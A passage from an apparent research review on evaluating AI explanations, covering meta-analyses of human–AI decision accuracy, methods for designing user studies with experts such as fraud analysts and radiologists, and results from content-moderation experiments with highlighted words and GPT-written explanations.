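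Even this estimate may be too high, because studies with weaker methods tended to report larger benefits. The average was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

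Explanations may still help under some conditions even if their average effect is close to zero. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they had decided correctly. People who saw explanations without feedback did worse than the better of the person and the AI ($g$ = −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive ($g$ = 0.30, from 24 effect sizes), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

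Feedback may help people learn when to trust a model, but this evidence for it is weak. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants feedback, and none tested the same task with and without it, so something else about those 10 papers may explain their better results. The finding would also be hard to apply in content moderation, where feedback is often slow or absent.

Most of these studies predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative systems and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The overall pattern was the same as in 2024. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g$ = −0.35).

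This time, people gained more from AI systems that gave explanations than from those that didn't. The analysis can't show that the explanations caused this, because it again compares different experiments and measures the gain over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the result as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Haag's estimate is better evidence of what an explanation adds, although it may not hold for fluent explanations from recent language models.

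These averages don't measure how much participants could have gained. A behavioural value near zero is much stronger evidence against explanations in a task like spotting fake hotel reviews, where people left most of the theoretic value unused, than in a task where they had already captured nearly all of it.

### Tasks with no agreed answer

The framework requires a correct answer for every case, and in content moderation people often disagree about it. In the HateXplain dataset, for example, the three annotators sometimes all chose different labels for the same post. A researcher can use the majority's label or the policy team's ruling, but the three values then measure agreement with that label or ruling. If a moderator recognises that members of a group are using a slur among themselves, and the annotators missed this, the framework counts her decision as an error and would give a negative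 value to an explanation that helped her see it.

Disagreement about the payoff is easier to handle. When there are only two actions, a payoff function amounts to a threshold, such as deleting a post if the chance of a violation is above 20%. Guo and colleagues calculate a signal's value at every threshold and report the lowest value. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, that remains true however people weigh wrongly deleting a post against wrongly leaving one up.

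The payoff can include more than accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology and bail decisions, a few rare errors may matter more than the average. The payoff can also include time. Explanations that let moderators review posts twice as fast with the same accuracy would be very valuable to a platform with a backlog, but would add nothing to a payoff that counts only correct decisions.

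### What people know and the model doesn't

If a moderator knows something that isn't in the post, such as a local dialect or yesterday's news, the ceiling calculated from the model's input is too low. To check for this, Guo and colleagues give the ideal decision-maker the moderators' verdicts as well as the input. If she improves from 95% to 97%, the moderators know something that the input doesn't contain. The ceiling rises to 97%, and the moderators have 7 points left to gain instead of 5.

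This check detects only knowledge that affects people's decisions. A moderator might half-recognise a phrase as a coded insult but keep the post because she isn't sure. The check would miss what she knows, but an explanation that highlighted the phrase might prompt her to use that knowledge. The true ceiling could therefore be even higher.

### Explanations for people who want to object

The framework can cover some of what an explanation does for the person affected by a decision. For example, a user whose post was removed must decide whether to appeal. The state is whether the appeal would succeed, and the payoff depends on the result and the effort of appealing. An explanation has value if it leads her to appeal when she has a good case and not to when she doesn't.

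People may also be entitled to a reason they can contest, whether or not it improves anyone's decisions. One reader of Hullman's blog post argued that subjecting someone to an unexplained decision fails to respect them as a person, and that an explanation might partly make up for this. The reader imagined an AI adviser that correctly predicts that a student will regret majoring in physics. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. Their decisions would look worse if judged only by regret, because that measure leaves out other things they care about.

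Another reader pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for her decisions may refuse to use a system she can't review, however accurate it is. An explanation could then be valuable because it makes her willing to use the system. A trial that required every participant to use the system would miss this benefit.

Hullman agreed with the first reader that a fuller theory should cover cases where the researcher has defined the decision wrongly. She added that, as far as she could tell, most vague papers on explainable AI were not about such cases, and their goals were unclear even for tasks where optimising a payoff made sense.

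## How to design a user study with domain experts

Trials that compare people's decisions with and without an explanation are most informative when the participants are domain experts trained to make those decisions, such as clinicians, fraud analysts or professional moderators. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) argues that a convincing study needs the real task, real data and real users, and a design that separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model.

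A study's design can change its conclusion. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases with and without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues later tested the same three analysts in a more realistic set-up and got different results.

### Proxy tasks and preference ratings

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers often ask crowdworkers to predict a model's output or to say which explanation they prefer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such results predict how well people make decisions with an AI's help. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

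In the proxy task, 183 crowdworkers saw 24 photographs of food along with the true fat content, and predicted whether the AI's answer would be that fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. For half of the photographs, the explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients that the AI identified, sometimes wrongly. In another experiment, people saw the same photographs with the AI's recommendation and an explanation, and judged the fat content themselves.

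People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred and trusted the explanations that showed similar plates. People who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they were better at recognising the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar plates. A researcher who asked this second group which explanation they preferred would have chosen the one that made them worse at recognising mistakes.

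Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's output forces people to pay attention to the AI, while people with a decision to make can ignore it. Their experiments show that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens with experts, because they used lay people and a simple question about food.

### The decision and its correct answer

The retailer in the fraud studies uses a model to score every purchase's risk from 0 to 1,000, and automatically approves purchases that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts mostly review the ones in between. A study should take its cases from this middle band, because analysts rarely see the rest.

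In fraud detection, past cases are convenient because the retailer already knows which purchases were fraudulent. In content moderation, no later event reveals the right answer, so the researcher has to decide in advance whose ruling will be treated as correct. The people who make that ruling shouldn't see the model's output, or its mistakes may end up in the reference answers.

The researcher also has to decide how much each mistake matters. Jesus and colleagues counted correct decisions, which treats a missed fraud of $2,000 like a wrongly blocked purchase of $20. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated how much of the possible revenue the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer. With the weights they chose, this is

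$$\text{loss} = \frac{3\,V_{\text{missed}} + 0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

where each $V$ is a total value in dollars: of the frauds the analysts approved, the legitimate purchases they declined, and all legitimate purchases. The 4 stands for the sale itself plus future business worth three times as much. The 0.8 reflects a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business. A missed fraud counts triple because the retailer loses the goods, pays a fee and may attract more fraud.

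Suppose that 15 of 100 purchases are fraudulent and each is worth $100. An analyst who misses 7 frauds and blocks 10 legitimate purchases is right 83% of the time and loses 8.5% of the possible revenue. Someone who approved everything would be right 85% of the time but lose 13.2%. If the study measured only accuracy, the analyst would appear to do worse than someone who approved everything.

About 15% of the purchases that analysts review are fraudulent. Jesus and colleagues raised this share to 50% in their study, and the analysts caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds, depending on what information they saw. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the unusual mix hurt the analysts' performance because they expected less fraud. Their later study kept the real proportion and let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

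### Who takes part

Experts set a realistic standard because a model that outperforms crowdworkers may not outperform professionals. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the model also looks more useful when participants are worse at the task, because they gain more by following it.

A job title doesn't guarantee the right expertise. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed patients from scans and short descriptions. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, but a fifth of the cases required more specialised knowledge than a standard textbook offers. The researchers therefore recorded each radiologist's specialism.

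Researchers should also ask participants about their experience with AI. Peters and Carman, who reviewed 220 user studies in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, note that people with a technical background have repeatedly responded to explanations differently from people without one.

### Comparison groups

Each version of the task is called an arm. A complete study has four:

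| Arm | What the expert sees | What a comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | The case | |
| Output only | The case and the model's output | Whether the model helps |
| Placebo explanation | The same, plus an explanation with no information about the model | Whether any explanation at all changes decisions |
| Real explanation | The same, but with a real explanation | Whether the content of the explanation matters |

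Without an output-only arm, a study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with a model and its explanations than on their own. Because the experiment had no output-only arm, the improvement may have come entirely from the model's predictions.

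The 35 neurosurgeons whose plausibility ratings Jin, Li and Hamarneh analysed were tested with the model's prediction but no explanation, as well as with both. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, they were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Without the prediction-only condition, the study could have credited the heatmaps with the whole 6-point gain, when 5.2 points came from the prediction.

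The fraud studies tested three explanation methods. Each showed the six features of a purchase that had most influenced its risk score. The later study added two placebos, one showing randomly chosen features and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
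|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Purchase and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With random features | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 study, the score made analysts less accurate, and every explanation method seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. But the analysts were most accurate when they saw only the purchase, with no score or explanation. Without that arm, the explanations would have looked like a success. Jesus and colleagues report that the apparent recovery was not statistically significant, although the later paper describes it as significant.

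In 2022, the score made analysts more accurate and much faster. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and they slowed the analysts down. The placebos gave similar results, so there is no evidence that the content of the real explanations helped. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss. The differences between methods could be due to chance, but they show that the two measures can rank methods differently.

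The analysts went through the arms in the same order in both studies, first without the score, then with it, then with explanations, so some of the speed they gained with the score may have come from practice. Practice may also explain why they were slower with SHAP than with random features. SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. Varying the order between participants would have reduced this problem.

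Researchers who can recruit only a few experts are tempted to drop all the control arms. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 doctors with dermatological expertise to diagnose skin conditions in 10 images. A model first predicted clinical features such as "plaque" or "scale", then used them to predict whether the condition was malignant. Doctors could change a feature and see the prediction update. One group also saw heatmaps.

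The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, while the model alone was right on 70% of the images. But every doctor saw the features, so the study can't show whether they would have done just as well with only the model's diagnosis or with no help.

The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they changed a feature and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing features helped doctors adjust their trust. But doctors may have changed features because they already doubted the diagnosis. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by letting doctors change features only on randomly chosen images.

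### Including wrong advice

Participants also need to see the model make mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the model's advice was correct, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Anyone who followed the advice blindly would have got every case right, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by being persuasive.

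The expert study in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* has the same problem. It used five cases of possible Alzheimer's disease, all of which the model had classified correctly. In 71% of responses, the experts accepted both the prediction and the reasons for it. They might have accepted wrong predictions just as often.

A milder version of the problem occurs whenever the model is more accurate than the participants, because even an uninformative explanation can raise their accuracy by making them follow the model more often.

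Researchers can guard against this by choosing cases where the advice is often wrong. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians each diagnosed 16 patients from written descriptions. Half of them also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for only 8 of the patients.

A study doesn't have to match the model's real error rate to predict how people will do in practice. Let $A_r$ be participants' accuracy when the advice is right, $A_w$ their accuracy when it is wrong, and $m$ the share of advice that will be right in real use. Their expected accuracy is

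$$\text{Acc} = m\,A_r + (1-m)\,A_w$$

Suppose an explanation raises $A_r$ from 80% to 90% but lowers $A_w$ from 60% to 50%:

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 74% | 78% |
| 90% | 78% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

A study with only correct advice would show a gain of 10 points and miss the harm from wrong advice. A study with equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs would show no overall effect, but a hospital or platform could use its separate results for each to calculate the effect at its own error rate, weighting each mistake by how much harm it does there.

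This calculation assumes that people react to each piece of advice in the same way whatever the error rate. They may not, because someone who sees the model fail in half the cases will soon stop listening to it. A compromise is to include more errors than normal but keep the model right most of the time, and to check whether reliance falls during the study.

The number of wrong outputs in the study also limits precision. If 12 experts each see 5 wrong outputs with explanations and 5 without, the margin of error on the difference in $A_w$ is about 18 percentage points. With 20 of each, it is about 9. Both figures ignore differences between experts, so the true margins would usually be wider.

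Researchers can also make the explanation wrong while leaving the advice unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases with an AI's recommendation. Without telling them, the researchers had shuffled the features in the explanations and the influence attributed to each, and experts had checked that none of the shuffled explanations matched a plausible clinical situation. If clinicians follow a recommendation as readily with a shuffled explanation as with the original, they aren't using the explanation to check the recommendation.

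### Keeping the advice the same

Asking a language model to explain itself can change its answer, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

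Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). But the diagnosis with reasoning was correct in 16 of the 20 cases, and the single diagnosis in 15. One more correct answer in 20 can raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, so the extra correct diagnosis may account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

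When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where advice made the most difference. When they analysed all cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the results still favoured the reasoning.

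They conclude that reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time when shown the reasoning and 30.6% when shown the single diagnosis. When shown the list of five, they chose its wrong first entry 80.0% of the time. GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

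A hospital choosing between formats may not care whether the reasoning helps its doctors or improves the model's answers. But a researcher who wants to know what the explanation contributes should keep the model's answers the same and show them with and without the explanation.

### What to measure

The main outcomes to measure are whether people decide correctly and how often they accept right and wrong advice. To see when advice changes people's minds, researchers often ask for a decision before showing the advice. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces, then did so again after seeing an AI's predictions. One group also saw heatmaps with the predictions. AI assistance had only a limited effect on participants' performance.

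Asking participants to decide before they see the AI's output can affect the result. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people made the best use of AI advice when they had to decide for themselves first. If the real system will show its output straight away, the study should do the same and have a separate group work unaided. Asking participants to think aloud can also make them try harder than they would at work.

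Researchers also need to measure the time a decision takes, including the extra work it creates for others. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for every purchase that an analyst referred to a senior colleague. With the score, analysts referred 2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision.

Participants' opinions are worth collecting separately from measures of how well they decide. The fraud analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but their decisions were no better. They rated the information lower in the placebo arms, so they seem to have noticed that those explanations were poor, yet they decided about as well as before.

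Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, recommend asking people how well they understand a system and also testing that understanding. People who overestimate their understanding may rely on the system too much.

### How many decisions a study needs

Suppose experts are right 70% of the time when they see only the model's output. To detect an improvement from $p_1$ to $p_2$, a study needs roughly this many independent decisions in each arm:

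$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power (the chance of detecting the improvement) and a 5% risk of a false positive. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% takes about 290 decisions per arm. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number, so detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250.

By the same formula, the 500 purchases per arm in the later fraud study were enough to reliably detect accuracy differences of about 7 points. A smaller benefit or harm from the explanations could have gone undetected.

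Detecting the average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis, 0.09 standard deviations, would take about 1,900 participants in each group. An expert study is unlikely to recruit that many. Researchers with access to a dozen experts should therefore choose a task on which people could improve a lot, using the checks that Guo and colleagues propose.

### Many decisions from a few people

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some experts are better than others. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in correct and incorrect decisions that comes from differences between experts. If $J$ experts make $k$ decisions each, the effective number of independent decisions in one arm is

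$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J\,k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.05, which means that experts' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Twelve experts who make 100 decisions each then provide only as much information as about 200 independent decisions. Having them review more cases can't raise that number above $J/\rho = 12/0.05 = 240$.

It helps a great deal if every expert works both with and without explanations, because a good expert then raises the results in both arms. The table shows the smallest improvement that a study with 12 experts and 100 cases each would have an 80% chance of detecting, if they start at 70%:

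| Design | Smallest detectable improvement |
|---|---|
| Six experts have explanations and six don't | About 17 points |
| All twelve have explanations for half of their cases | About 9 points |

The second figure assumes that the benefit of explanations varies between experts with a standard deviation of 5 points.

If experts work both with and without explanations, those who have seen many explanations may keep looking for the same features after the explanations are removed. Half of the experts should therefore start with explanations and half without. Each case should also appear in both arms, so that neither arm gets the easier cases.

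The cases in a study are a sample, just as the participants are. Spitzer and colleagues collected 2,020 diagnoses, but of only 20 cases. By comparing radiologists' average scores, researchers can learn something about how other radiologists might do on those cases, but much less about how anyone would do on different ones. A mixed-effects model can account for variation between people and between cases by estimating them together.

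No analysis can make up for having only three participants. The two fraud studies are good evidence about how those three analysts worked, but another analyst might use explanations quite differently.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, the main outcome and the planned analysis before collecting data. It matters because studies of explanations usually have many arms and outcomes. Amarasinghe and colleagues report nine measures for each arm. Comparing each of five kinds of explanation, including the placebos, with the score alone on all nine measures gives 45 comparisons. About two of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

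The plan should also set a weight for the cost of each mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues based their weights partly on interviews with the analysts after the experiment. Nothing suggests they chose the weights to get a particular result, but setting them in advance would rule this out. Where the costs are uncertain, researchers can commit to reporting results for a range of weights.

Whether to use a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, is another choice to settle early. Alongside their study of doctors, Furby and colleagues had 104 lay people play blackjack with advice from a model. Players who saw the cards and totals that the model had recognised chose the best move more often than players who saw only its advice. The p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 on a two-sided test. A two-sided test is usually better because explanations can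 also make decisions worse.

### What simulated users can replace

Before taking up experts' time, researchers can screen explanations with simulated users. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes SimEvals, which trains a machine learning model on what a participant would see, such as the purchase, the risk score and the explanation, together with the correct answer. If including the explanation doesn't improve this model's fraud detection, the explanation probably adds little usable information. In the fraud setting, the SimEvals results matched the analysts' results.

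Chen and Talwalkar say that SimEvals don't imitate how people decide, so they shouldn't replace user studies. A simulated user reads everything on the screen and never becomes tired or overconfident. It can miss the benefit of a highlight that reminds an expert of something she overlooked, and the harm of one that leads her to abandon a correct decision. Language models may also be poor substitutes for participants, because their predictions often differed from people's in Hong and Roth's experiment.

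Simulated users are therefore useful for discarding weak explanations and for testing a study's materials. Measuring reliance requires people, but they don't always have to be experts at first. Chen and Talwalkar worked with a specialist in peer review to design a simplified version of the task of matching papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but these participants made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores.

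Participants matched documents better when highlights marked similar passages in the two documents than when they saw the scores alone. These highlights didn't explain the model. Chen and Talwalkar planned to test the highlights next in a more realistic setting.

### How researchers run these studies now

Most published studies fall well short of this standard. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies. They found that most studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations and lacked a baseline or placebo explanations. Most also used participants and settings that did not closely resemble the real ones.

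In Peters and Carman's review of 220 papers, 194 (88%) gave no reason for their sample size, and 150 (68%) drew conclusions about people or users in general. There was no evidence that the papers with these broad conclusions had larger samples than the others. Replications are also rare, according to a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, so the pair of fraud studies is unusual.

Medical research has similar gaps. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that tested whether explanations influenced clinicians' decisions. A 2026 cancer imaging review by Fotopoulos and colleagues covered 371 publications, of which 193 validated their explanations in some way, most often by asking experts or users. Few publications tested explanations in clinical work.

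*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It found that 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. That 11% is still far above the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found with their narrow search. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers agreed with it on 22 of the 25 answers they checked. This error rate of about 12% is large relative to the 11% result, so the true share of papers with a user study could be quite different.

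They argue that researchers keep inventing methods without first deciding what an explanation is for. According to their checklist, a new paper should include a precise definition of its goal, claims an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users in the intended setting.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only four had run a user study to evaluate their explanations, while 15 had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Fifteen respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

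## What user studies of explanations in content moderation found

Five experiments published between 2020 and 2024 compared how people judge posts with and without explanations. Only one recruited professional moderators, and the machine-written explanations came from models that are now long out of date. The results seem to conflict, since explanations sped people up in two experiments and slowed them down in another. Explanations clearly improved accuracy in only one experiment.

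### Highlighted words

The oldest of the five studies is Carton, Mei and Resnick's *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), which uses data they collected in 2018. They took 96 comments from discussions between Wikipedia editors. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so they first asked 108 crowdworkers which comments were toxic, with 54 people judging each one. Another 480 crowdworkers then each saw 48 comments and predicted what share of the 54 judges had called each one toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned five cents for every correct prediction.

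Some participants saw only the comment. Others also saw a model's prediction, the words it had highlighted, or both. The model makes its prediction from the highlighted words alone, so unfaithful highlights are unlikely to explain poor results. Two further groups saw the prediction with different highlighting, which marked either only the most toxic passage or individual words that a much simpler classifier treats as toxic in any context.

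| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreed with the model | Toxicity underestimated | Toxicity overestimated | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
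| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Adding highlights to the prediction did not change accuracy. People who saw the prediction agreed with the model about 10 points more often, which helped them when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and highlights didn't change that either. The keywords did no worse than the model's own highlights, even though they came from a different classifier and didn't always fit the prediction. As in the studies of fraud analysts and fake hotel reviews, there is no sign that it mattered what was highlighted.

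The researchers picked comments that the model often got wrong, so that explanations couldn't improve accuracy just by persuading people to agree with it. The model was right on half of these comments by the dataset's original labels, as intended, but on only 37.5% by the votes of the 108 crowdworkers. The instructions also warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable". On an ordinary sample the same model is right 86% of the time, and people might use its highlights differently there. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

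Highlights cut the time per comment by about 2 seconds compared with showing the prediction alone, but this only brought people back to the speed of those who had no help. Seeing the prediction alone had slowed people down, presumably because they stopped to reconcile it with their own view.

Showing highlights without the model's prediction changed which mistakes participants made. They underestimated a comment's toxicity in 35.3% of their predictions, compared with 27.6% without highlights, and overestimated it in 13.3%, compared with 17.9%. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere. When participants also saw the model's prediction, adding highlights shifted errors in the same direction, but not significantly.

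Whether a platform would welcome this shift depends on how much worse it considers leaving up a toxic comment than removing a harmless one. The shift could also be larger or smaller in practice, because people who rarely see toxic comments probably judge them differently. Half of the comments in the experiment were toxic by the dataset's original labels, compared with about 10% of the full dataset.

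The model highlights little or nothing when it classifies a comment as non-toxic. When shown highlights, people agreed less often with its "toxic" predictions and more often with its "non-toxic" ones, so they questioned highlighted evidence more readily than a lack of it. This matters more for a moderator who also handles user complaints about posts the classifier passed than for one who reviews only flagged posts.

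### Reasons that argue for a verdict

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested how far written reasons sway people. The study used 100 tweets from HateXplain, half labelled hateful by a majority of its annotators and half labelled normal. For every tweet, GPT-3 wrote a short reason and a step-by-step one for each of the two verdicts.

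The 2,400 respondents, all from the United States, rated how hateful a tweet was from 1 to 5. Those who saw an explanation also rated its quality. There were eight versions of the task and three ratings per tweet in each, which works out at one tweet per respondent. The table shows the average hatefulness rating in seven of the versions:

| What respondents saw | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
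|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short reason why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short reason why it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short reasons | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is not | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |

With one-sided explanations from GPT-3, seven of the eight average ratings moved in the direction the explanation supported, five of them significantly. The remaining version only described the tweet's context, without taking a side, but still significantly lowered the ratings of normal tweets.

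Respondents gave most explanations middling to good marks, but these marks were a poor guide to which explanation was right. For tweets labelled hateful, the short reason for the correct verdict scored 3.60 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and the reason for the wrong verdict scored 2.33. For tweets labelled normal, the wrong reason scored higher, at 3.37 against 3.03. Relying on the more persuasive reason would therefore have helped a moderator catch hate speech, but not avoid removing harmless posts. However, respondents rated the normal tweets 3.16 without any explanation, slightly above the middle of the scale, so many of them may not have shared the annotators' view that these tweets were harmless.

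Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This is much weaker evidence than the shift in average ratings. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict of three people who saw an explanation differed from that of three other people who did not. Two such panels would often disagree even if explanations had no effect. If 70% of all people consider a tweet hateful, two randomly chosen panels of three reach different verdicts 34% of the time. At 90%, they still do so 5% of the time. Half of the tweets had divided HateXplain's annotators. A second group without explanations would have shown how many verdicts change by chance, but the study did not include one.

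Showing both arguments side by side kept average ratings close to those of people who saw only the tweet. Pairs of step-by-step arguments also led to fewer changed verdicts than pairs of short reasons. But these pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. When the researchers excluded those 69, the number of changed verdicts fell further. That could mean reading both sides protects people, or just that careful readers give more consistent ratings.

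*The explanation makes sense* (2026) compared how brief and detailed explanations from a GPT model influence people annotating news articles. The model produced the two kinds separately and could give the same article a different label in each, so annotators may have been reacting to the label as well as to the length of the explanation.

### Reasons that spell out what a post implies

Some posts are hard to moderate because nothing in them looks hateful. *BiasX* tested explanations that identify the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies, or show why an aggressive-looking post is harmless. In one example, someone asks for "one of the boys" to carry a heavy object for a woman, and the explanation is that this implies women are physically weak.

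The 454 crowdworkers in the experiment had completed a short training and correctly labelled two easy posts. Each judged the same 30 posts: 10 easy ones, 10 subtly toxic ones and 10 that looked toxic but weren't. A classifier had got the 20 hard posts wrong, and two of the researchers agreed on their correct labels. Participants chose between allowing a post, allowing it with a warning, and two stricter actions, and only one of the four counted as correct for each post.

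| What participants saw | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy | All posts | Median seconds per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% | 10.6 |
| Targeted group | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% | 14.6 |
| Explanation by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% | 15.0 |
| Explanation by the researchers | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 14.9 |

Explanations written by the researchers, whom the paper calls experts, raised accuracy by more than 7 points on both kinds of hard post. GPT-3.5's explanations made no difference overall. They raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, a gain the paper's summary mentions, but lowered it by 2.1 points on the harmless ones.

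That zero combines large effects in opposite directions. The share of participants who correctly flagged a post denying a trans woman's gender rose from 39.7% without an explanation to 60.2% with GPT-3.5's explanation. For a post joking that in Alabama a dating site and an ancestry site are the same website, the share fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. GPT-3.5 missed the suggestion of incest and described the post as a joke about two unrelated websites. Its explanations pointed to the right verdict on only 6 of the 10 subtly toxic posts.

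Participants hardly noticed the difference in quality. Among those who read GPT-3.5's explanations, 77.1% agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who read the researchers' explanations. Anyone who had asked only for opinions would have concluded that the two sets were equally good.

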